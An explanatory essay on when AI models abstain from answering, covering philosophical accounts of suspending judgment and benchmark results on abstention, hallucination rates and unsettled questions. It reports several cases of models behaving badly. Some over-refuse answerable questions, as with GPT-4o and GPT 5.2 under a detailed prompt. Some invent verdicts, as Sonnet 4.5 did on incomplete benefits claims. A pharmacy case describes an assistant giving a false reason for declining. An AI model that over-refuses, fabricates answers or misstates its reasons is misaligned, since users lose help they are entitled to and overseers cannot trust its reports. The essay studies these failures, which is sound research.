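A classifier may abstain because an input is an outlier, meaning that it is too unlike anything in the training data. A cat is an outlier for a program that identifies dog breeds, and so is a husky in snow if all the training photos were taken in summer. A classifier may also abstain because an input is ambiguous, as when a dog has the build of a retriever and the coat of a Labrador.

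Schuster connects these cases to the philosopher Alexandra Zinke's distinction between positive and privative reasons for suspending judgment. A positive reason directly supports suspending. For example, someone might suspend judgment on whether a lottery ticket will win because the draw is fair. A privative reason is a lack of sufficient reason to believe any answer, because evidence is either missing or evenly balanced. Schuster counts ambiguity as privative, since the evidence supports several answers and none of it supports abstaining. Being an outlier counts as positive, because a program can detect it before considering any breed.

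Both kinds of reason can occur in machines, but matching them to outliers and ambiguity isn't convincing. A husky in snow leaves the program with little usable evidence about the breed, which is a privative reason by Schuster's own description. If tumours with the same measurements turn out to be malignant half the time, an ambiguous tumour is much like the lottery ticket, Schuster's example of a positive reason. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on this match.

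Whether abstaining amounts to suspending judgment depends on how engineers build the option to abstain. In an attached system, abstaining is a separate step from classifying. The step may come first and block unfamiliar inputs, so that the classifier never runs on them. More often it comes afterwards. The classifier picks an answer as it would without the option, and the extra step rejects that answer if the classifier's confidence is below a threshold.

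In a merged system, abstaining is one of the classifier's own outputs, learned in the same training as the rest. There are two ways to teach it. In labelled abstention, people mark some training examples, such as blurred photos, "abstain". Unlabelled abstention replaces these marks with a small penalty α for abstaining and a larger one for an error, so the program learns to abstain where guessing has the higher expected penalty.

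Schuster concludes that only merged systems can qualify as suspending judgment, because suspension responds to the same question that a belief would answer, here "What breed is this?" An attached system abstains in response to a different question, "Is this answer certain enough?" A merged system has abstaining as an option alongside "husky" and "Labrador", so it abstains in response to the breed question.

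Schuster also distinguishes between the merged systems, using work by Ferrari and Incurvati. People may suspend judgment because they think a question has no determinate answer, or because they can't find the answer with the evidence they have. Labelled abstention resembles the first attitude, since the trainer has declared that certain images have no breed to report. But this makes "abstain" another correct answer to learn, and Schuster admits that choosing it may not be suspension. Unlabelled abstention resembles the second attitude and is the better candidate for suspension.

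### Whether a check on certainty rules out suspension

Raleigh's account seems to favour the systems that Schuster excludes. If suspending judgment requires a view about one's own evidence, a step that checks whether an answer is certain enough appears to help a system meet that requirement.

Schuster anticipates this objection and makes two replies. One is that a person who suspends judgment is first undecided and then assesses that indecision, whereas an attached system has already selected an answer. But a system can select the most likely answer without settling on it. If a classifier gives husky 45% and retriever 40%, its best guess is "husky", but a person with the same degrees of confidence would be undecided. In that case the indecision comes first and the check then assesses it, as Schuster requires. The reply is stronger when the classifier is 78% confident and the threshold is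 80%, because the system then arguably has an answer and merely withholds it.

The other reply is that the classifier and the check are two systems, so neither assesses *its own* evidence. This depends on where one draws the boundary of a system. The reply is reasonable if a separate company runs the check, but less so if both belong to one product that gives the customer a single response.

Attached systems still fall short of Raleigh's account, but for a different reason. His account requires that one stay neutral because one believes one can't tell. In an attached system, the check affects only the output, not how decided the classifier is. Systems that block an input beforehand are even further from suspending judgment, because they never evaluate the possible answers.

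### Whether choosing the cheapest output is indecision

Unlabelled merged systems have their own difficulty. They abstain when it costs less than answering, and choosing the cheapest option is a decision.

Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that a dog is a husky. It answers if it was trained with α at 0.2 but abstains if it was trained with α at 0.05, although its evidence and confidence are the same in both cases. Raleigh notes that a demon who rewarded people for suspending judgment would give them a practical reason to do so, which is separate from whether their evidence justified it. The penalty α works like the demon's reward. A classifier that abstains at 90% confidence because errors carry a heavy penalty is comparable to a person who thinks the dog is a husky but won't bet on it.

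Abstaining for practical reasons fits better with accounts that treat suspension as an act. People often put off judgments for practical reasons, and Wagner holds that high stakes can justify staying undecided for longer. But Crawford's account requires an intention, and it would be implausible to attribute one to a program that sorts photographs.

Chow's rule raises a further problem for the contrast. With α at 0.2, a perfectly trained merged classifier abstains on the same inputs as an attached system with the same probabilities and a threshold of 80%. Schuster can reply that the inner workings matter, as they do when two people give the same answer for different reasons. But the merged classifier's inner workings need not include any assessment of its evidence. It may have only learned to associate certain inputs with abstaining, which would make it similar to Raleigh's simple creature.

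### Autonomy and explanation

Schuster claims two further advantages for merged systems. They abstain more autonomously, in the modest sense that they learn when to abstain instead of following a programmer's rule. They can also explain an abstention better, because they link it to features of the input.

An experiment by Thulasidasan and colleagues supports the claim about explanation. They gave random labels to 10% of a classifier's training images and added a smudge to each of those images. The classifier learned to abstain on smudged images without any training image being labeled "abstain", and a heat map of the features that influenced it highlighted the smudge. When they scrambled the labels of all the monkey pictures, the heat map highlighted the monkeys' typical features. The only explanation an attached system can provide is that its confidence was below the threshold.

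The advantage is smaller than it looks, because a heat map that highlights a monkey shows what triggered the abstention but not that the labels were unreliable, which the user would need to know. Schuster concedes that an attached system with an explainable classifier can give indirect reasons, for example that the head looks like a husky's and the tail like a retriever's. These reasons may be more useful to the user than the heat map.

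The claim about autonomy holds for a fixed threshold but not for every attached system. The probes that engineers fit to a language model's internal activity are separate from the model, but they learn from examples which answers are likely to be wrong. Even where merged systems are more autonomous, this isn't evidence that they suspend judgment, because a program can learn a habit on its own without forming an opinion about anything.

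### Language models that say "I don't know"

A language model produces "I don't know" the same way it produces an answer, so in Schuster's terms its abstention is merged. If a separate program replaces the model's doubtful drafts with "I don't know", the abstention is attached. Fine-tuning on examples of when to decline resembles labelled abstention, and reinforcement learning with a smaller penalty for declining than for errors resembles unlabelled abstention. A prompt instruction to decline when unsure fits neither of these two kinds, because it doesn't change the model's parameters.

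The wording of a reply is poor evidence that a model has suspended judgment. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of abstention, uses another model to classify each reply by its wording. This is a sensible way to measure behaviour, but it can't reveal what produced that behaviour.

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models logic questions that asked whether a conclusion was true or false. Every question had a definite answer. When the prompt offered "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" had almost the same effect. Without the extra option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had declined.

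Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option can trigger abstention without genuine uncertainty, but the evidence supports a weaker claim. Random guessing would score 50%, so a model could score 66% by working out about a third of the answers and guessing the rest. One model also explained that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty, so even a meaningless word may have expressed doubt. Still, if a model would have worked out the answer under a different prompt, its evidence can hardly be the reason it was neutral.

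When Ling and colleagues asked the models to choose between two explanations for why they had abstained, in at least 94.6% of cases the models chose the one that said the question was unanswerable. That explanation was false, but Raleigh's account allows the belief about one's evidence to be false, provided it is the reason for the neutrality. A choice between two explanations, made after abstaining, can't establish that it was.

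**After fine-tuning.** Friedman allows that brain surgery could make someone agnostic about a question they had never considered, so engineering a model's disposition to decline doesn't rule out suspension. The trigger for that disposition matters more. If training has connected "I don't know" to an internal sign that the answer is missing, the model has something like the belief Raleigh describes, but if the trigger is a style of question, it has only a habit. Lindsey and colleagues' work on Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests a mixture, since the features for declining were active by default and recognising a name could switch them off.

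**After visible reasoning.** A model that writes out its reasoning can come much closer to suspending judgment. It may list possible answers, find that nothing favours one of them, and conclude that it can't tell. This looks like Raleigh's belief followed by the neutrality it justifies, or like Agnes settling on her indecision. But the reasoning may not produce the reply. Ling and colleagues used a separate classifier to read the reasoning that preceded models' unwarranted abstentions, and found that in 40.6% of cases the reasoning had reached the correct answer before the model replied "Unknown". The figure is rough, because the classifier failed to find the correct answer in about a third of all the reasoning even when "Unknown" wasn't an option. The reverse also happens, as with the Qwen3 models that noticed a payphone rate was missing but stated a price anyway.

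The table applies the four accounts, using Schwitzgebel's undemanding "belief*" and similarly undemanding notions of aim and intention.

| "I don't know" comes | Friedman | Raleigh | Wagner | Crawford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under a prompt | No, unless the model also aims to find out | Only if signs of missing evidence cause the reply | No, since nothing shows a commitment | Possibly, if following the instruction is intentional |
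| After fine-tuning | No, unless the model also aims to find out | Yes, if training linked the reply to such signs | No, if it is only a habit | No, if it is only a habit |
| After visible reasoning | Yes, if the model goes on to search or ask | Yes, if the stated doubt causes the reply | Yes, if the model adopts its indecision as the result | Yes, if the model holds off for a stated purpose |

Jurors who withhold judgment because a judge told them to still do so intentionally, so the entry for Crawford under a prompt is less generous than it may seem. Friedman's account is hard to satisfy because most non-answers end the inquiry. An assistant would use the opening year if the customer mentioned it later, which shows some sensitivity to information, but it isn't trying to find out the year.

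These conditions can be tested to some extent. A model that has suspended judgment should stay neutral when someone rewords the question or removes the "Unknown" option, shouldn't rely on either answer in related tasks, and should give an answer once it receives good evidence. Ling and colleagues' models often didn't stay neutral when the "Unknown" option was removed.

### The four pharmacy cases

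In case A, where the assistant lacks the branch's opening year, it may or may not be suspending judgment. If it declines because it has found nothing in its training or documents that gives the year, it satisfies Raleigh's account in the undemanding sense. If it declines by habit, it is at most undecided. If an outside program blocks the draft answer "1998", the model has produced an answer and only the reply is neutral.

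In Case B, the request for a stimulant recipe, refusing is not suspending judgment on any of the four accounts if the model has the necessary chemical information. Even Crawford's account concerns omitting to judge, and the assistant only withholds the answer. If its information is too vague to produce an answer, the assistant may also be undecided, but that isn't why it refuses.

Case C is harder to dismiss, because some philosophers think a person can suspend judgment on something they still believe. Flamini (2024) defends a mental act of this kind, and Wagner describes a lay judge, Luke, who hears an illegally obtained recording. Luke believes the recording but must decide the verdict as if he didn't, which Wagner calls hypothetical suspension. The assistant in case C differs from Luke because it keeps quiet about the ibuprofen in the rival's product but still uses that information to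 warn a customer not to take both tablets. To do what Luke does, it would have to reason as though it had no information about the rival's product, and the customer would get no warning.

In case D, an assistant could report, without suspending judgment itself, that pharmacologists haven't settled how paracetamol relieves pain. It could have learned this like any other fact about pharmacology, and it might still favour one mechanism whenever a customer asked for its best explanation. On Raleigh's account, it would be suspending judgment only if it favoured no mechanism and the state of the evidence was the reason.

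## How well current systems know when not to answer

Researchers can test whether a system declines the right questions without settling whether it suspends judgment. They label each question in advance as one the system should answer or one it should decline, ask it both kinds, and compare its replies with the labels.

### Why one score is not enough

Recall is the number of questions a system correctly declines divided by the number it should decline. The over-abstention rate is the number it wrongly declines divided by the number it should answer. Precision is the number it correctly declines divided by the total number it declines.

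Suppose the pharmacy tries three assistants on 100 questions, of which 40 have no reliable answer and 60 do. One assistant declines every question, another answers every question, and a selective one declines 30 of the 40 that have no reliable answer and 6 of the 60 that do.

| Assistant | Recall | Over-abstention | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines everything | 100% | 100% | 40% | 57% |
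| Answers everything | 0% | 0% | – | 0% |
| Selective | 75% | 10% | 83% | 79% |

A developer who reported only recall, or only over-abstention, could get a perfect score from a system with no judgment. The assistant that declines every question has perfect recall but is useless, while the one that answers every question never over-abstains but makes something up 40 times.

The last column combines precision P and recall R into one number, F1 = 2PR/(P + R). The resulting ranking of the three assistants is sensible here, but it depends on the mix of questions. If 80 of the 100 questions had no reliable answer, the assistant that declines everything would score 89%, while the selective one, behaving as before, would score only 85%. It therefore helps to compare any result with the score for declining every question on the same test.

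Most tests also use a broader definition of over-abstention than the strict one. They count every answerable question the system declined, even if it would have answered incorrectly.

### A second model as judge

Models decline to answer in too many ways for a program to detect by matching phrases, so testers usually have another model classify the replies. *AbstentionBench* uses Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, to read each question and reply and output "yes" or "no" for whether the model declined. The classifier agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

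Suppose such a judge misclassifies 12% of abstentions and 12% of answers. A model that actually abstains on 90% of questions will appear to abstain on about 80%, and one that abstains on 10% will appear to abstain on about 20%. These errors shrink the differences between models but don't change their ranking. The ranking can change if the judge makes more errors on one model's style than on another's.

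Some replies are hard for anyone to classify as an answer or an abstention. If a user asks "What is the capital of Georgia?", a model might reply that it is Tbilisi if they mean the country and Atlanta if they mean the American state. This good reply counts as an abstention if the model is supposed to avoid committing itself, and as an answer if the judge sees two correct capitals.

Using several judge models helps less than one might hope. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) reports that three judge models agreed with one another 92.3% of the time about abstentions and 89.4% of the time about correct answers. The paper's judge matched human annotators only 84% of the time, which suggests that the models share some mistakes.

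Models can also judge their own work more leniently than that of other models. For *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had four models write test questions and check both their own and one another's. On average, the models approved 91.0% of their own questions and 82.1% of those by other models, so the researchers kept only the questions that all four approved.

### Questions that cannot be answered as asked

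*AbstentionBench* draws on 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and a supply of answerable ones for comparison. It sorts the reasons for abstaining into six types, illustrated here mostly with pharmacy questions:

- **Answer unknown:** nobody has an agreed answer, as with how paracetamol relieves pain.
- **False premise:** the question assumes something untrue, such as that an antibiotic cures the common cold.
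- **Stale:** the answer may have changed since the model's training, as with this week's opening hours.
- **Subjective:** the answer depends on personal taste, as with the nicest-tasting cough syrup.
- **Underspecified context:** a necessary detail is missing, as when an owner asks how much of a drug to give a dog, at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating its weight.
- **Underspecified intent:** the question has several readings, as with "Is the cream safe?" in a shop that sells ten creams.

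The unknown and subjective types call for an open answer rather than an admission of ignorance, but the scoring treats all six alike.

The 20 models in the study, which include GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were good at declining to answer questions when nobody knows the answer. Recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines to answer, was close to perfect on one set of such questions but close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with patient details missing. Size made almost no difference among the Llama models, which ranged from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

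The best-known finding is that training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average. This figure comes from two comparisons in *AbstentionBench*: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, the model it was built from, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Both reasoning models did worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects their training had concentrated on. They often invented details missing from the question, and often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer.

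Two further experiments support the finding. In Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released copies from each stage of training, abstention fell after the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. Letting s1.1 reason for longer, up to 4,096 tokens, raised its accuracy but left abstention unchanged on one set of problems and lowered it on another. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the testers varied its reasoning effort, so the pattern is clearer for the open models than for commercial ones.

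In 2026, Li and Gu tested three sizes of Qwen3 model on questions that included the mathematics, history and graduate-level science parts of *AbstentionBench*. When both correct answers and correct abstentions were counted, the models scored 62.0%, 63.0% and 63.9% on those parts without an instruction about abstaining in the prompt, and 71.9%, 77.8% and 81.1% with one. Model size therefore made little difference without the instruction and more with it.

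Qwen3 models of this size are a poor guide to the strongest systems of late 2026. The AA-Omniscience results discussed later are more informative about those systems, though they cover questions a system lacks the knowledge to answer rather than questions that are themselves faulty.

### Flawed source documents

The documents that an assistant receives with a question may themselves be defective. *RefusalBench* tests this by damaging good ones. (What it calls refusals are abstentions.)

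Muhamed and colleagues began with 100 questions, each with a passage, that all the leading models in the study answered correctly. The generating models then used 176 recipes to alter the question or the passage. One original asks when the East India Company took control of India. The altered version asks about "the company", and its passage also mentions the Dutch East India Company, so the question is ambiguous. The other kinds of alteration are contradictions, missing information, false premises, requests for more detail than the passage has, and requests for opinions or predictions.

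Each kind of alteration comes in three strengths. A model should still be able to answer after the mildest alteration and decline after the two stronger ones. The resulting set has 1,600 questions, about a third of them answerable. A second set has 1,506 questions, each with several documents. An expert checked 180 questions from each set and accepted 93.1% from the first and 88.3% from the second.

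The test covered over 30 models, none newer than 2025. Each had to either answer or give a code for the kind of flaw. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on single passages, declining with the right code 73.0% of the time, but its score fell to 36.1% with several documents. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score with several documents, at 47.4%.

GPT-4o's results show again why recall alone is misleading. The model declined all but 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it also declined more than 60% of the answerable ones. It had answered the undamaged versions of those questions correctly, so small disturbances in the wording, not a lack of ability, made it decline.

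Models could notice a flaw without identifying it correctly. GPT-4o gave the right code for only 54.1% of the flaws it noticed. Models in general tended to default to "missing information". When a question asked for more detail than the passage contained, they chose that code 82% of the time on average and the intended one 8% of the time.

Muhamed and colleagues read this as shallow understanding, but the coding scheme may explain part of it. If a question asks for a city's average income and the passage gives two people's salaries, "missing information" is a fair description. The results for ambiguity are more damaging, because models answered half of the ambiguous questions they should have declined.

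### Searching for an answer that does not exist

Models are better at finding answers when they can search the web or a document store. Xie and colleagues tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half unanswerable, with and without a tool for searching Wikipedia. They matched the two halves for length and subject so that a model could not tell them apart by style. For example, "How many eggs do tigers lay?" is paired with an answerable question about how many cubs a tiger has.

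With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while correct abstention on the others fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Xie and colleagues give the relative changes, 24.0% and 12.8%.

The fall was concentrated in one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, and one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly. Still, search consistently failed to help, and it roughly doubled the computation needed for each correct result.

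The underspecified questions were hardest with or without search. Models declined 27.7% of them without search and 22.0% with it. Searching for the capital of Georgia, for example, can't establish whether the user meant the country or the US state. Abstention improved when the retrieved pages indicated that an answer was unknown or a premise was false.

OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini became worse at abstaining when it was allowed more searches. As the limit rose from zero to 19, correct abstention kept falling, while accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search and levelled off after about seven. The same study's evidence that more reasoning also harms abstention is weaker. Correct abstentions fell from 46.6% at low reasoning effort to 45.4% at high effort, a difference of about seven questions.

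### Deciding a benefits claim with facts missing

Deciding a benefit claim too early can cost someone their income. In 2015, Michigan's automated unemployment system falsely accused more than 20,000 residents of fraud. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that episode and tests whether current models would wait for the facts before deciding.

The researchers worked with Colorado's labour department, which gave them its training materials for staff who decide claims. They used these to write 250 questions, 56% of which lacked one to four facts needed for a decision. Every system received the relevant law and guidance. The correct response to an incomplete case was "inconclusive", which in practice means an official has to find out more.

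Under a standard prompt, GPT 5.2 deferred in 30% of the incomplete cases, Gemini 3 in 15%, and Sonnet 4.5 and Google's NotebookLM in 8% each. Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. The four systems' overall scores ranged from 42% to 54%, lower than the 56% a program would have scored by answering "inconclusive" every time.

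The standard prompt is part of the problem because it told the models to "provide clear determination" and did not mention that they could defer. Afane and colleagues also tried a detailed prompt, which told the models to check each legal requirement and to output "inconclusive" when critical information was missing. The table shows the share of cases each model handled correctly.

| Model | Complete cases, standard prompt | Incomplete cases, standard prompt | Complete cases, detailed prompt | Incomplete cases, detailed prompt |
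|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |

The instruction made a large difference to all three models. It also led GPT 5.2 to withhold decisions in clear cases. Afane and colleagues present this as a general trade-off, but on clear cases Gemini 3 lost only two points and Sonnet 4.5 gained six. Even with the instruction, Sonnet 4.5 decided most of the incomplete cases.

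Their own method, SPEC, guides Sonnet 4.5 through separate steps, each with its own instructions. Suppose a claimant quit after their employer cut their pay from $35 to $25 an hour. SPEC first copies the relevant passages of law and guidance word for word, without drawing conclusions. One instance of the model then turns these passages into a checklist. In this case, the checklist would include whether the pay cut was unreasonable and whether the claimant objected to it.

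Another instance compares the checklist with the facts of the case. It marks an item as satisfied only if it can quote a supporting passage. Otherwise it marks the item as unaddressed and judges whether the gap could change the outcome. For example, the file may state the local wage for the job but not whether the claimant objected. A supervising instance then reviews the checklist and the markings, and can overturn them.

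In symbols, R is the set of requirements, F is the set of facts, and the gap is

G = {r ∈ R : F does not satisfy r}

If G contains anything critical, SPEC outputs "inconclusive" and lists what the official should find out. It decides the claim only if nothing critical is missing.

SPEC was right in 89% of both the complete and the incomplete cases. Separating the steps seems to matter. Accuracy on incomplete cases fell to 75% when one instance did all three jobs in a single pass, and to 70% when the supervisor's job was merged with the fact-checking.

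This is the most encouraging result among these studies, but the evidence for it is narrow. Afane and colleagues made the incomplete cases by deleting facts from complete ones, whereas real files contain vague statements and conflicting accounts. SPEC also needs a document that lists the facts a decision requires. A pharmacy could write one for questions about doses, including the patient's age and other medicines. A checklist would not help the assistant with a question about the year the branch opened, because the missing fact is the answer itself.

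### What a "hallucination rate" divides by what

AA-Omniscience tests what models can recall across fields such as law, health and software. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs it and publishes the results for new models within days of release. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

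The denominator leaves out every question the model got right, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. Readers can easily mistake this for the share of a model's answers that are false. *KGHaluBench* (2026) calculates something closer to that share by dividing hallucinations by the replies that were not abstentions.

In autumn 2026 the hallucination rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, yet ranks that model second only to Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy on the same test. Fable 5.2's rate is also high, at roughly 57%. Its accuracy is 79% and its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67%, so it gets about 12% of all questions wrong. Dividing that by the 21%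 it doesn't answer correctly gives the 57%.

The next table shows how these measures come apart, using four invented models and 1,000 questions. The top row has roughly Fable 5.2's proportions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of answers given | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows a lot, often guesses | 790 | 120 | 90 | 57% | 13% | 67 |
| Knows less, rarely guesses | 400 | 24 | 576 | 4% | 6% | 38 |
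| Knows little, guesses fairly often | 200 | 320 | 480 | 40% | 62% | −12 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% | – | 0 |

The model that knows a lot has the highest hallucination rate, but the one that knows little would give a user far more false answers. A model can have both a high rate and high accuracy because the rate covers only the questions it fails to answer correctly, and a very accurate model has few of those. Guessing also raises the accuracy score by producing some correct answers by luck, for the reason Kalai and colleagues gave. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list, 8%, but it is so small that it is unlikely to have learned many of the answers.

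The net score is better in this respect, but it depends on an assumption about how harmful errors are. Subtracting one point per error is equivalent to Kalai and colleagues' scoring with a threshold of 50%. If each error instead subtracts k points, the model in the top row scores 79 − 12k and the cautious model below it scores 40 − 2.4k. The cautious model scores higher once k exceeds about 4, which corresponds to a threshold of 80%.

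Models of both styles have topped the AA-Omniscience ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Gemini 4 Carbon first in late October, and Fable 5.2 has since overtaken it. Carbon's hallucination rate is 4% at medium effort.

A model's general ability is a poor predictor of whether it will decline to answer when it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) found that some models with strong results elsewhere guessed so often that they did badly on its test, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did well. Artificial Analysis (September 2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the rate of guessing from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions before testing GPT-6.2 Astra, so that model's rate of 59% doesn't show that guessing had increased again.

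Models have improved over the year. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which announced the original test, reported that all but three models at the time were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The improvement doesn't appear to come from memorising the published questions, because across 86 models, scores on those questions were almost identical to scores on a set that Artificial Analysis keeps private.

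### Whether the stated reason is the true one

These tests mostly measure whether a model declined, and only *RefusalBench* scores the reason. AA-Omniscience puts all unattempted questions in one category, so training a model to avoid all legal questions would lower its hallucination rate without teaching it any law. *AbstentionBench* deliberately excludes refusals made for safety or policy reasons. Its labels for unknown and stale answers also go out of date.

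*RefusalBench* comes closest to checking models' reasons for declining, but it checks them against the flaw that the testers planted, not against whatever made the model decline. GPT-4o declined most of the mildly altered questions, which still had an answer, so it may also have declined many of the seriously damaged ones merely because something looked odd. When it then gave the correct code, the explanation fitted the document but may have had little to do with the decision. Ling and colleagues' models likewise attributed abstentions to the question when the prompt's wording had caused them.

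A tester can check a system's stated reason for declining to answer by removing that reason. Suppose a pharmacy's assistant says it can't tell whether a cough syrup contains alcohol because the leaflet doesn't list the ingredients. The tester adds the ingredients to the leaflet, changes nothing else and asks again. If the assistant still declines, the missing ingredients don't fully explain its refusal. If it answers, it passes the test, but one success is weak evidence because models' responses vary between attempts.

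Case C needs a different test because the assistant's true reason for declining is an instruction that the customer can't see. If the assistant says "I have no information about that product", a judge model will record a clear abstention. To detect the false reason, the tester would have to ask the same question with and without the pharmacy's ban in the prompt. If the assistant names the ingredient without the ban but claims not to know it with the ban, its stated reason is false.

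## Leaving a question open when nobody has settled it

In case D, a customer asked how paracetamol relieves pain, and the right reply was an open answer. To give a good open answer, an assistant has to recognise what kind of unsettled question it has received and check that the question is still unsettled.

### Four kinds of unsettled question

Nobody knows how paracetamol relieves pain, but the question has an answer that ordinary research could find. A good open answer gives the leading proposals and the evidence for each. One proposal is that the drug reduces the production of prostaglandins in the brain and spinal cord, where they heighten pain. Another is that the body turns some of the drug into a compound that acts on pain pathways. The assistant should also mention what is settled, such as the maximum dose.

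Other questions have a correct answer that perhaps nobody can find. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) gives the example of the 10^10^10th digit of pi. The digits of pi are fixed and mathematicians know how to compute them, but this position is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros, far beyond what any computer can reach. A good AI system would explain this obstacle and add that there is no known reason to favour one digit over another. It would also say only that the digit may be impossible to find, because somebody may discover a shortcut.

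For some questions, no fact would make one answer right and the rest wrong. If a customer asks at exactly what temperature a fever becomes "high", the assistant should explain that people use the word loosely and that medical guidelines that need a cut-off choose one. It should then give the usual range and offer to answer a more precise question, such as when to call a doctor.

People may also agree on the facts and disagree because their values differ. Should a pharmacist who objects to the morning-after pill be allowed to refuse to sell it? Some people give more weight to the pharmacist's conscience and others to the customer's access. A good open answer first states the facts plainly, including how soon the pill must be taken and what the law requires, and then gives the best argument on each side.

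It can be unclear whether an open question has an answer. The continuum hypothesis states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Mathematicians can neither prove nor refute it from the standard axioms. Some philosophers conclude that the question has no determinate answer, while others conclude that it has one that new axioms might reveal. The same problem can affect questions that sound practical. Live Science's *Mathematicians Discovered a Computer Problem that No One Can Ever Solve* describes a machine-learning method, EMX, that can solve a certain problem only if the continuum hypothesis is true.

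Researchers who train models to handle such questions classify them differently. *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!* (2024), which aims to have models explain why a question has no known answer, uses the categories futuristic, incomplete, incorrect and ambiguous. The last three describe faults in a question's wording, which the user can often fix. The paper's example of a futuristic question is which stock will perform best in 2030. The answer is not yet known, but anyone will be able to look it up in 2031.

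### How an open answer can be wrong

"Nobody knows" is a claim about the state of human knowledge, and it needs evidence like any other factual claim. "I don't know" describes only the assistant. In case A, the assistant doesn't have the year the branch opened, but the staff may well have it, so the assistant could truthfully say "I don't know" but not "nobody knows." A model that replied "experts disagree" whenever its confidence was low would report many settled questions as open.

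False balance means presenting positions as equally well supported when they aren't. The usual example is a settled question, as when an assistant gives "both sides" on whether antibiotics cure colds. It can also happen with open questions. If most of the evidence came to favour one account of how paracetamol works, the question might still be open, but a reply that gave every account equal weight would mislead the user.

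Evidence can't rank the positions in a dispute about values the way it can in a dispute about facts, so balance means stating each position as its supporters would. This balance doesn't extend to factual errors made in support of a position. If someone uses a false claim about how the pill works to defend a pharmacist's refusal to dispense it, the assistant should correct the claim and still present the argument from conscience fairly.

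### "Unsolved" is a fact with a date

On 26 August 2026, Brown University (2026) published an article about efforts to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed. Thirteen days later, OpenAI published a solution. Two other famous problems were solved that autumn.

| Problem | Result | Released in 2026 |
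|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with a smooth outside force | Flows can blow up | 8 September |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | False | 26 October |
| Navier–Stokes, with no outside force | Flows can blow up | 20 November |
| Riemann hypothesis | True | 20 November |

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that a basic logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI's AI refuted it, and *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Many results in computer science had relied on the hypothesis. A model with older data that called it "open, but a standard assumption" would be wrong about its status and would point the user towards the wrong answer.

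The Riemann hypothesis is about where a certain function equals zero, and has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge found a proof while working with Claude. Alpöge published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers confirmed the proof within a day. They checked that the formal statement expresses the hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independent programs accept the proof.

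A problem can also be partly solved. In October 2026, anyone asking about Navier–Stokes needed to be told that the version with an outside force was solved and the version without one was not. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of 372 mathematical results on 6 October. About 63% were full solutions, and another 27% settled special cases. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

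ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a list that language models ranked by importance, gives each problem one of several statuses. In its 6 October edition, 238 problems were open, 243 were open with some cases solved, 11 were open with a disputed claim of a solution, six had claims under review and two had a provisional place. But only 148 of the 500 entries had separately dated notes on their status, and the edition predates the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by six weeks.

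A problem can be labeled "open" even after someone has solved it. Thomas Bloom maintains a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier. For an obscure problem, "open" may mean only that whoever keeps the list hasn't come across the solution.

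### A test that penalises the right answer

*The Impossible Test* (Noever and McKee, 2024) gave language models 675 multiple-choice questions that nobody could answer at the time. Only "I don't know" counted as correct. The best models chose it 62% to 68% of the time. GPT-4 chose it for 35.8% of the harder problems but only 20.0% of the easier ones, so it was more likely to make up an answer when a problem looked manageable. As with recall, a program that always declined would score 100%.

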